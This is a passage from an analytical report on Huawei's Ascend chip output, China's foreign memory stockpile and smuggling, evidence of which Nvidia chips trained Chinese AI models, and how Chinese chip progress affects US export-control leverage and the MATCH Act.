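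SemiAnalysis was less accurate about 2026. Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends than in 2025 because it would run out of foreign memory. They were right about how little HBM Chinese factories would supply, if Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 is correct. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei went on to use it in the 950PR, which accounts for half of the company's estimated output in 2026.

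The 950PR figure is also a weak point in Epoch AI's estimate, because it comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. That match is not an independent check if half the estimate comes from Huawei's plans.

Huawei's revenue forecast suggests that Epoch AI's estimate is about the right size but may be somewhat high. Huawei expected about 12 billion dollars of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from 7.5 billion, based on orders it already had from customers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At early 2026 prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about 12.5 billion dollars, not counting any 950DTs. Discounts for large customers or orders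 taken later in the year could also explain the gap.

Most of the people making these estimates have a stake in the argument over export controls. McGuire wants to keep the controls, Patel and colleagues want to tighten them, and Kessler's agency administers them. It isn't obvious which way this would bias their numbers, because a low estimate suggests that the controls work and a high one suggests that they need strengthening. Kessler made both arguments at the same hearing in 2025, warning that China was catching up quickly just after giving the lowest of these estimates. In July 2026, he asked Congress to raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), but his written testimony gave no new figure for Huawei.

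### The foreign stockpile

Estimates of Chinese output include chips with foreign parts. Many 2025 Ascend chips, for example, contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies through Sophgo, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Chinese companies had also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. According to Patel and colleagues, 7 million of those stacks arrived in the month between when the US announced the HBM controls in December 2024 and when companies had to comply.

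Epoch AI estimates how much of the memory was left when 2026 began. It assumes that 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. From the number of chips Huawei had made by then, and allowing for packaging losses, it works out that the company had used about 7.6 million. A 910C takes eight stacks, so the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for

$$\frac{2.8\text{ million}}{8}\times 0.8=280{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

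Memory smuggled in during 2025 would allow another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to 430,000. That is well short of the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei had planned for 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that memory smuggled in 2026 would allow a further 80,000 950DTs. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, because it infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

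By this count, about a third of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips contain foreign HBM. They account for a larger share of its compute, about 43 per cent, because a 910C is faster than a 950. Without them, Huawei's output would fall from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 500,000.

Huawei's switch to the slower 950 also means that chip counts overstate its growth. The number of Ascends nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, but if SemiAnalysis is right about the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, their total compute rose by only about half.

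SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects the HBM to run out by the end of the year. So when Xi visited Washington in September, Huawei was using up the last of a stockpile it had no legal way to replace.

Whether output drops in 2027 depends mainly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expected the company to reach 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of that year. If its output grows steadily, then after allowing for the five-month delay, CXMT would start more than three times as many wafers for 2027's chips as for 2026's. At the same yields, Huawei could then make around 800,000 current 950DTs with Chinese memory, more than replacing the 510,000 chips that relied on foreign memory in 2026. Officials who trusted CXMT's schedule could reasonably have been optimistic. But CXMT had not yet shown that it could make HBM in volume, and Huawei's next chips may each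 need more memory.

Huawei doesn't seem to be relying on that schedule. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei would have little need to ask if it expected plenty of Chinese HBM in early 2027. However, The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, so its report is little help in estimating how many 960DTs Huawei could make this way.

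### Whether supply is catching up with demand

A week before the summit, Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had admitted it could not keep up with demand for its own chips. In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had predicted that the world would have too much computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025). If Chinese leaders believed his prediction, they had a good reason not to worry about American chips.

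Rising prices support the admission. AI chips normally get cheaper as they age, but Chinese ones were becoming more expensive, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Between January and September 2026, the price of a 950PR card rose from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and the older 910C's rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about 37,000 dollars. That is nearly twice the 20,000 dollars Epoch AI assumed when it found that the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar. At the higher price, the 950DT offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

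Huawei's costs were rising too, so higher prices don't prove that demand exceeds supply. Memory was scarce worldwide, and Chinese buyers on the grey market paid several times what others did. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of one unit of a recent kind of HBM had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a 950DT used four stacks at that price, its memory alone would cost about $16,000.

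But customers kept ordering at the higher prices. The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 for the year, and gave ByteDance chips that Iluvatar had set aside for its own use, according to one of Reuters' sources. DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an AsiaAI.FYI newsletter relaying a Taiwanese report. If that is right, DeepSeek alone wanted half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, including those with smuggled memory.

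McGuire argues that the shortage will get worse because the compute needed to train a leading AI model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and Chinese production has no prospect of matching that. The comparison is loose, since a country's demand for chips may grow more slowly than the compute used in its largest training runs, and developers can get more from each chip when chips are scarce. Still, even if demand only doubled in 2026, a rise of about half in Huawei's compute would not keep up. The shortfall therefore probably widened that year, as the higher prices and large orders also suggest.

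Foreign chips fill part of the gap in China's supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's total. This share is much larger than Huawei's output would suggest because it counts all the chips Chinese companies have accumulated over the years, including imported and smuggled ones, as well as those they rent overseas. China's share is likely to shrink, since Nvidia's production in 2026 alone exceeds the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk used as the total for the world's leading chip designers.

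Smuggling may have added as much compute as a year of Huawei's production. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s.

The H200s that Beijing was holding back would also have added a lot of computing power. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong in November had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that exporting chips of this kind would erode the US lead in compute. It also expects Huawei's production, even at its peak, to fall well short of Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply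 instead of replacing Huawei's.

If so, keeping H200s out does little for Huawei's sales in the short run. Keeping them out to secure later customers requires China to be confident in what its factories will be able to make around 2028, but not in what they can make in 2026.

### Why the gap with Nvidia can grow anyway

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and about three times as many in 2026, if Epoch AI is right. Nvidia has grown too, from a much higher base. In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its compute falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's production slightly more than doubles and each new generation of its chips is much faster than the last.

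Epoch AI's forecast to 2028 breaks the gap into two parts. To see what China could sustain without the stockpile, it counts only Ascends with Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM for its chips, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 CXMT has expanded and Nvidia's advantage in memory is down to 11 times, but its newer chips get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte:

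$$73\times 2.7\approx 200\qquad\text{and}\qquad 11\times 9\approx 100$$

Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold, from roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents to 1 million, while Nvidia's grows from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Nvidia's lead therefore halves as a ratio, but the gap in H100-equivalents more than quadruples. Chinese and American officials could accurately cite these figures to show either that China is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

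Which measure is more useful depends on what the compute is for. A company serving its existing customers needs enough chips for them, however many Nvidia makes, but one trying to train a model as large as the best American ones has to compete with American developers whose supply is growing by tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year. Huawei also does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects its total to rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028, again counting only chips with Chinese HBM.

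With more memory, China would eventually run into other limits on chip production. Huawei could use more processor dies per gigabyte of memory, as Nvidia does, but it would then need many more wafers from SMIC, and yield would matter as much as memory does now.

Epoch AI also considers a very optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. That would be about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least 13 times its 2026 output but only about half to three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output.

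## What Chinese AI developers run on and what they lack

By late 2026 Chinese AI developers could run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they apparently trained most of the best ones on Nvidia's, including restricted Blackwells. The developers' choices are good evidence of what the Ascend can already do, because these companies bear the losses when a chip doesn't work.

### Which chips trained the models of 2026

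Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which contain clues about the hardware. Engineers start a new model by filling it with random numbers that depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and training does not erase every trace of them. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Unemployment Labs, provides the best technical evidence. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for ones that would reproduce those traces.

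| Developer | Model | Chip on which the model started |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July) and K3.1 Pro (November) | Nvidia Blackwell |
| MiniMax | M3 (June) | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash (October) | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Alibaba | Newest readable Qwen | Nvidia Hopper |
| Zhipu | Newest readable GLM | Nvidia Hopper |
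| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | No trace of Nvidia |

The method was right about all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. Chance alone should produce matches of at most about 8 standard deviations, while the best matches for the Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385. Specially configured AMD chips could leave similar traces, but the US restricts those too.

A fingerprint identifies the chip on which engineers created the model, and they could in principle have trained it on another. But a company with scarce Blackwells would seem to have little reason to use them only for the first step. More importantly, a model trained in Malaysia would look the same as one trained in Beijing, so the results don't show that anybody broke the law. The Hopper family also includes the H800, which Nvidia sold to China legally until 2023, so Alibaba and Zhipu may have used chips they had owned for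 years.

American officials had already accused Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of using Blackwell chips. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell, and used others in Thailand. The fingerprint of Kimi K3 matches the GB200 or GB300, which is consistent with the accusation. Owning the servers would have broken US export rules, but renting them in Thailand before November generally would not have.

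Bloomberg then found documents for a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers in China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, while Unemployment Labs estimates that training K3 took 2,000 to 3,000. The B300 also has a different number of cores from the chips that match K3. If the deal was real, Moonshot was probably adding to a larger supply from elsewhere.

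ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, so outsiders can't inspect their weights. But Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into a site in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. If they run at the B300's speed, they would match the computing power of about 81,000 H200s, eight times what ByteDance had received in mainland China by August.

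LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, is the best candidate for a large model trained without Nvidia chips. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work). The phrase doesn't identify a manufacturer, but Meituan may well mean Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei calls its own linked systems SuperPoDs.

### Why running a model is easier than training one

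DeepSeek uses Huawei's Ascend chips mainly for inference, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Feng (2026) likewise reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips had succeeded at inference but struggled with training.

One reason is that training requires many more chips to work together. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights (parameters). At 4 bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which would fit on seven of Huawei's 950PR chips with a little room left for users' text. In training, the chips must also hold the proposed changes to each weight and a record of earlier changes. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 25.6 terabytes in total, which would fill the memory of 200 such chips before they had processed any text.

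#### Software

Developers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Many companies run models with vLLM, which works on Huawei's Ascend chips only through a separate plug-in that rewrites large parts of it. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascends, found that the Ascend version only partly matches the CUDA version's features, to a degree that varies by release.

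Even inference, which means running a finished model, takes extra work, but a company only has to adapt the calculations that turn a prompt into an answer. Training also requires the backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to an error, and engineers have to make it run efficiently on every chip.

DeepSeek has tried to make the move easier. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a way of overlapping calculation with communication, which DeepSeek tested on Nvidia and Ascend chips. The technique made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, although the version it released publicly was for Nvidia's CUDA. In September, six days after the summit, DeepSeek began publishing programming tools for Ascend chips that it had developed with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

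#### Links between chips

The same report allows a rough check on whether Huawei's links are fast enough for inference. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so chips have to send pieces of text to whichever chips hold the right experts. DeepSeek calculates that this traffic need not slow the work down as long as

$$\frac{\text{calculations per second}}{\text{bytes sent per second}}\leq 6{,}144$$

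An Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion calculations a second, and Huawei advertises links that carry about 1 trillion bytes a second, so the chip does about 1,000 calculations for each byte the links can carry. The links could run at a sixth of their advertised speed and still keep up with the chip.

Training puts other kinds of traffic on the links. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained V4-Pro further on Ascend 910Cs and reports in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) that communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time before its engineers improved the system. Traffic between experts accounted for less than 8 percentage points of that. Combining partial results and sharing changes to the weights took 25 points, and passing work from one group of chips to the next took 19.

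#### Reliability

When a chip fails during inference, the operator can send the request to another copy of the model. In training, the whole group of chips usually has to stop and return to the last saved version. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a group of seven would have a failure about every nine months, while a group of 5,000 would have almost three a day. Small calculation errors are also more dangerous in training, because they can build up over weeks and ruin the model.

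### A success and a failure on Ascend

The Shenzhen project is the best-documented success. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the project used a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to the Shenzhen government. The engineers first tried a publicly available recipe, which used only 11.7 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. They then divided the model among the chips differently, moved some tasks to ordinary processors, and used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest pieces of code. These changes raised the figure to 34.2 per cent, close to the 35 per cent that Unemployment Labs assumes for Nvidia chips.

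The slowest calculations came from the way V4 selects which parts of a long text to consult. They took about a quarter of the computing time, but the calculating units were mostly idle while they waited for scattered data. Ordinary matrix multiplication, by contrast, kept the Ascend's main calculating unit more than 90 per cent busy. An Ascend can therefore do well on regular work, but each new model design may need months of specialist programming.

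The institute did post-training, which adapts an existing model. This raised V4-Pro's average score on planning and scheduling problems from 70 to 77 per cent. DeepSeek had already done the far larger job of pre-training, in which the model learned from 33 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use the chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, according to the newspaper. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The newspaper's anonymous sources described unstable chips, slow links and weaker software.

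A shortage of Ascends would not explain this failure. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active parameter and token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time, so pre-training it would take

$$6\times 49\ \text{billion}\times 33\ \text{trillion}\approx 9.7\times 10^{24}\ \text{calculations}$$

At the speed the Shenzhen engineers reached, about 5,600 Ascend 910Cs could do that in 75 days. With the recipe they started from, it would take about 16,000. Either number is a small part of Huawei's annual output. A developer needs many more chips for experiments and for serving customers, but Huawei could supply enough for one final run if the chips worked well together.

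Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to try again, with Ascend 950s as the main hardware for training its next model. Anonymous industry sources described the plan to a Chinese newspaper. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* adds that DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips. A successful V5 trained mainly on Ascend chips would be much better evidence of self-reliance than anything available at the time of the summit.

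### Signs of a shortage

DeepSeek has been unusually open about its lack of compute. When it launched V4 in April, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash. It blamed the price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited availability, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek told customers to expect slow service until Huawei's 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year.

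But a month later DeepSeek made a 75 per cent price cut on V4-Pro permanent, lowering the highest rate from 24 yuan per million tokens to 6. Lower prices attract more use, so a company that was very short of chips would normally avoid them. Ascends may have arrived early, though Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters, noted that DeepSeek would not confirm this. DeepSeek may also have found ways to serve more customers with each chip, or decided to lose money to win customers. The April statements are good evidence of a shortage at launch but weaker evidence of one in September. The order for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs is more informative about September.

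Old Nvidia chips also remained in use. In August, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) described H20s as widely deployed, although their memory and speed are poorly suited to so large a model. LMSYS, which develops software for running AI models, put considerable effort into making V4-Pro work well on these chips. Companies often keep old hardware as long as it is profitable, so the continued use of H20s doesn't by itself prove a shortage.

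If Ascends were good enough, the lengths developers went to for Blackwells would be harder to explain. ByteDance's planned site in Malaysia would cost billions of dollars and make its models depend on Malaysia's electricity, laws and relations with Washington. Unemployment Labs estimates that buying enough Blackwells for five of the training runs it examined would cost more than half a billion dollars, not counting experiments or failed attempts. Smuggling carries legal risks, yet it happened on a large scale, going by the estimate that 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

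### How close Chinese models are to American ones

The strongest evidence that Chinese developers have enough compute is the quality of their models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on an index that combines many tests. For each open model, it gives the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

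On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November, and it grew by a day each day that no better open model came out. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. American companies may also have had better unreleased models.

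Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind on reasoning. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare models for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

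Even by the least favorable of these figures, Chinese developers are doing far better than their supply of domestic chips would suggest. But the 93-day gap does not show that Chinese chips are sufficient, because Moonshot apparently used Nvidia's Blackwell chips to make its model. The gap is evidence of what a good Chinese laboratory can do with American hardware.

Chinese developers may also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. CSIS, the Washington think tank, says three major American developers have reported distillation attacks. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3.

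The dates suggest that Fable 5 contributed only part of K3's ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. That would have left time to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but K3 must have learned most of its general knowledge earlier. Moonshot could also have distilled older American models. Distillation reduces a developer's need for chips but doesn't remove it, because the developer still needs a strong model of its own to benefit much.

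Efficiency is a more creditable explanation. When processing a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's V4-Pro does 27 per cent as many calculations per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and needs a tenth as much memory to keep track of the text. If calculation is the limit, the same chips can produce nearly four times as many tokens. The savings are smaller for short prompts, and American companies can copy the methods that DeepSeek publishes.

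Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi, even though export controls don't stop Amazon from buying Nvidia's chips. Talent, data and methods evidently matter a great deal too, so the size of the gap doesn't prove that a country has enough chips or too few.

The tests also measure the best model a company can make, and making one takes a few thousand chips for a few months. They don't measure how many people can use the model or how many ideas the company's researchers can try at once. A country with far less compute could therefore stay close on test scores while its developers turned customers away and ran fewer experiments.

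### What the companies want and what Beijing thinks

Chinese AI companies and the officials who negotiate over chips can reach different conclusions from the same facts. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote for DigiChina in May that the top AI firms wanted American compute "especially for workloads where domestic capabilities still offer no real substitute". Training large models is one such workload. An executive at Moonshot has to release a competitive model within months, while an official can wait for Huawei's chips to improve.

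Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that Moonshot got around both American export controls and Chinese import controls. If so, one of China's most successful AI companies was unwilling to rely on the domestic chips that Beijing wanted it to use.

Xi may still have been confident. Leaders probably hear more about how Chinese models rank than about the chips behind them, and a company that has evaded import controls has good reason to keep quiet about its hardware. News in June that Ascends had trained a DeepSeek model would have sounded encouraging, especially to someone who did not distinguish post-training from pre-training. Officials could therefore have overestimated how much Huawei's chips had contributed.

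They could also have known where the compute came from and seen little need to ask for more. DeepSeek released V4 in April and Moonshot released K3 in July. By the time Xi reached Washington, both companies had apparently obtained the Blackwell chips that his negotiators would have asked Trump to sell.

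## What self-reliance does to American leverage

A promise from Trump to sell Blackwell chips was worth less to Xi if Chinese companies could already rent or smuggle them, or if Huawei could make something nearly as good. In either case, American negotiators had less to offer, even if Chinese developers were still badly short of compute.

American officials use export controls for two purposes. One is denial, keeping chips and tools out of China to slow it down, whether or not Beijing ever bargains. The other is leverage, getting something in return for lifting a control, which works only if Beijing would make concessions to have it lifted. The two conflict because Washington has to give up denial to get those concessions. On the eve of the summit, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, complained that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according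 to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That complaint is natural if the goal is denial, but a control that Washington would never lift is useless as leverage.

### What relief is worth to Beijing

The most Beijing would pay for relief is the difference between what China could do with American supply and what it can do without it. A small example with invented numbers shows how this changes as Chinese chips improve. Suppose Chinese factories make D units of compute a year, Washington could release another A units, and each doubling of China's compute is worth 10 billion dollars to Beijing. Its top price, in billions of dollars, is then

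$$10\times\log_2\left(\frac{D+A}{D}\right)$$

where the logarithm counts the doublings. If Washington always has 100 units to release, the results are:

| Chinese output | Output plus American chips | Compute that denial costs China | The most Beijing would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | $10 billion |
| 300 | 400 | 100 | $4.2 billion |
| 700 | 800 | 100 | $1.9 billion |

Denial costs China the same 100 units in every row, but Beijing's top price falls by four-fifths.

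The argument that Huawei's progress reduces what China would concede for American chips assumes that extra compute matters less to a country that already has more. This is reasonable if companies give their first chips to their most urgent work. But if Chinese leaders think they are in a close race with American developers, they might value the last chip as much as the first, and Huawei's progress would not reduce what they would concede at all.

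Washington also has a minimum price, which is the harm it expects from letting China have the chips. If American officials put that harm at 5 billion dollars, the two sides could make a deal in the first row of the table but not in the others. In those other rows, negotiators would have little reason to raise chips, even though China would still be 100 units short. This could explain the silence on chips at the September summit, even though Chinese companies were paying triple for H200 servers. However, Washington may also see less danger in 100 extra units if its rival is already well supplied. Its minimum price would then fall too, and a deal might still be possible.

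American chips can also take customers from Huawei. If Beijing puts that cost at 3 billion dollars, its top price in the last row falls below zero, and it would refuse the chips even for free. Chinese officials treated most of the H200s roughly this way. As long as they do, the American rules on the H200 deny China very little, because Beijing is already keeping the chips out.

The most Beijing would concede for American chips depends on the ratio of the computing power Washington offers (A) to what China produces itself (D), so Washington can offset Chinese progress by offering more. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in computing power, while a million of Nvidia's B300s would equal about two and a half times that output. American negotiators could therefore keep their leverage for years by offering newer chips, but each such deal would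 give away more of the lead that withholding chips protects.

### Where leverage survives

#### Finished chips

Washington has little leverage left over the H200. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Huawei expects to match the chip's speed in early 2027. It also reports that Beijing had already turned to promoting domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales in China. Nvidia reported that these sales made up less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

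Blackwell chips are a better bargaining tool because Chinese developers have no good substitute for training large models. But every Blackwell that a company smuggles in or rents abroad gives China computing power without a deal, so Beijing would concede less for relief from the controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Better enforcement therefore increases American leverage even if Huawei's chip production does not change. The November rule on overseas data centres probably made relief more valuable to Beijing than it was at the summit.

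#### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is probably where Washington had the most to offer in 2026. SMIC could make far more processor dies than Chinese suppliers could provide memory for. A million imported HBM stacks would let Huawei finish about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs on top of the 300,000 it could finish with Chinese memory, based on the figures used earlier to estimate its output.

Extra memory would help China this much only because SMIC can make more processor dies than China has HBM for. If SMIC could make only enough dies for 300,000 chips, more HBM would not let China make more chips. Chinese progress in making processors therefore increased American leverage over memory, and Chinese negotiators asked for looser HBM rules in 2025. This leverage will shrink quickly if CXMT starts making HBM in volume, so it is worth more to Washington now than it will be in a few years.

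#### Chipmaking tools

Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, written soon after Trump approved H200 sales to China, argues that chipmaking tools are the real chokepoint. A handful of companies in allied countries make them, they are far harder to smuggle than chips, and China needs them to become self-reliant in chips. Controls on finished chips need constant revision because companies design around each new limit.

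SMIC still depends on foreign DUV machines, and China has no EUV machine ready for production, so Beijing would probably make large concessions for relief from export controls. But Washington can trade access to a machine only once, and the machine then helps SMIC make chips that reduce what Beijing would concede for Nvidia's. Servicing is easier to bargain with. A lithography machine needs parts, calibration and software updates for as long as it runs, so a government that controls the servicing can offer or withhold it every year.

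#### Design software

In July 2025 Washington dropped its two-month-old licence requirement for chip-design software in exchange for Beijing's agreement to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. Chinese design firms presumably had no adequate replacement for the software at the time, although Beijing also had other reasons to settle. Most Chinese companies have been able to buy the software since then, so Washington is denying China little, but it could threaten to restrict sales again. It would probably win smaller concessions for backing down a second time, because Chinese firms have had more than a year to prepare.

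### The MATCH Act and the allies

American controls on chipmaking tools lose much of their effect when a Chinese factory can buy from a Dutch or Japanese company instead. The Vandenberg Coalition, an American group that supports tighter rules, complains in its *STATEMENT* that allied companies can still sell and service tools in China that contain American technology, even though American toolmakers cannot sell such tools there.

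Senators Andy Kim and Pete Ricketts introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close this gap. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Kim, 2026) describes the bill's target as "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries can't build themselves, which also fairly describes where Washington still has leverage.

As introduced, the bill would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The national ban would stop unlisted Chinese companies from buying DUV machines that listed ones cannot. If allies did not adopt equivalent controls within 150 days, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign-produced direct product rule.

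#### Its progress through Congress

The bill's supporters attached it to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The chip measures were in a large package of Senate amendments that had to wait until after the November elections.

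Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval needed.

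Five days later, the MATCH Act's passage looked less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Congress had not passed it as of 8 December.

#### Why allied cooperation matters

The Dutch government has the most to lose, because ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from China. It argues that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned two days of talks in Washington that week to try to block the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The bill could also affect the Japanese toolmakers Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

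Washington could compel foreign toolmakers to follow its export controls, since their machines contain American parts and technology. But this gives ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design out the American parts, which would weaken the rule that lets Washington compel them. Willing allies can also help in ways that are hard to compel, such as watching who services old machines and telling American officials about suspicious orders.

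South Korea matters mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei wants. Both also have factories in China. The draft bill exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned plants there, which could cover Samsung's in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi and Dalian. But the exemption mentions only exports, so it may not cover repairs and updates, according to *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (Nam, 2026).

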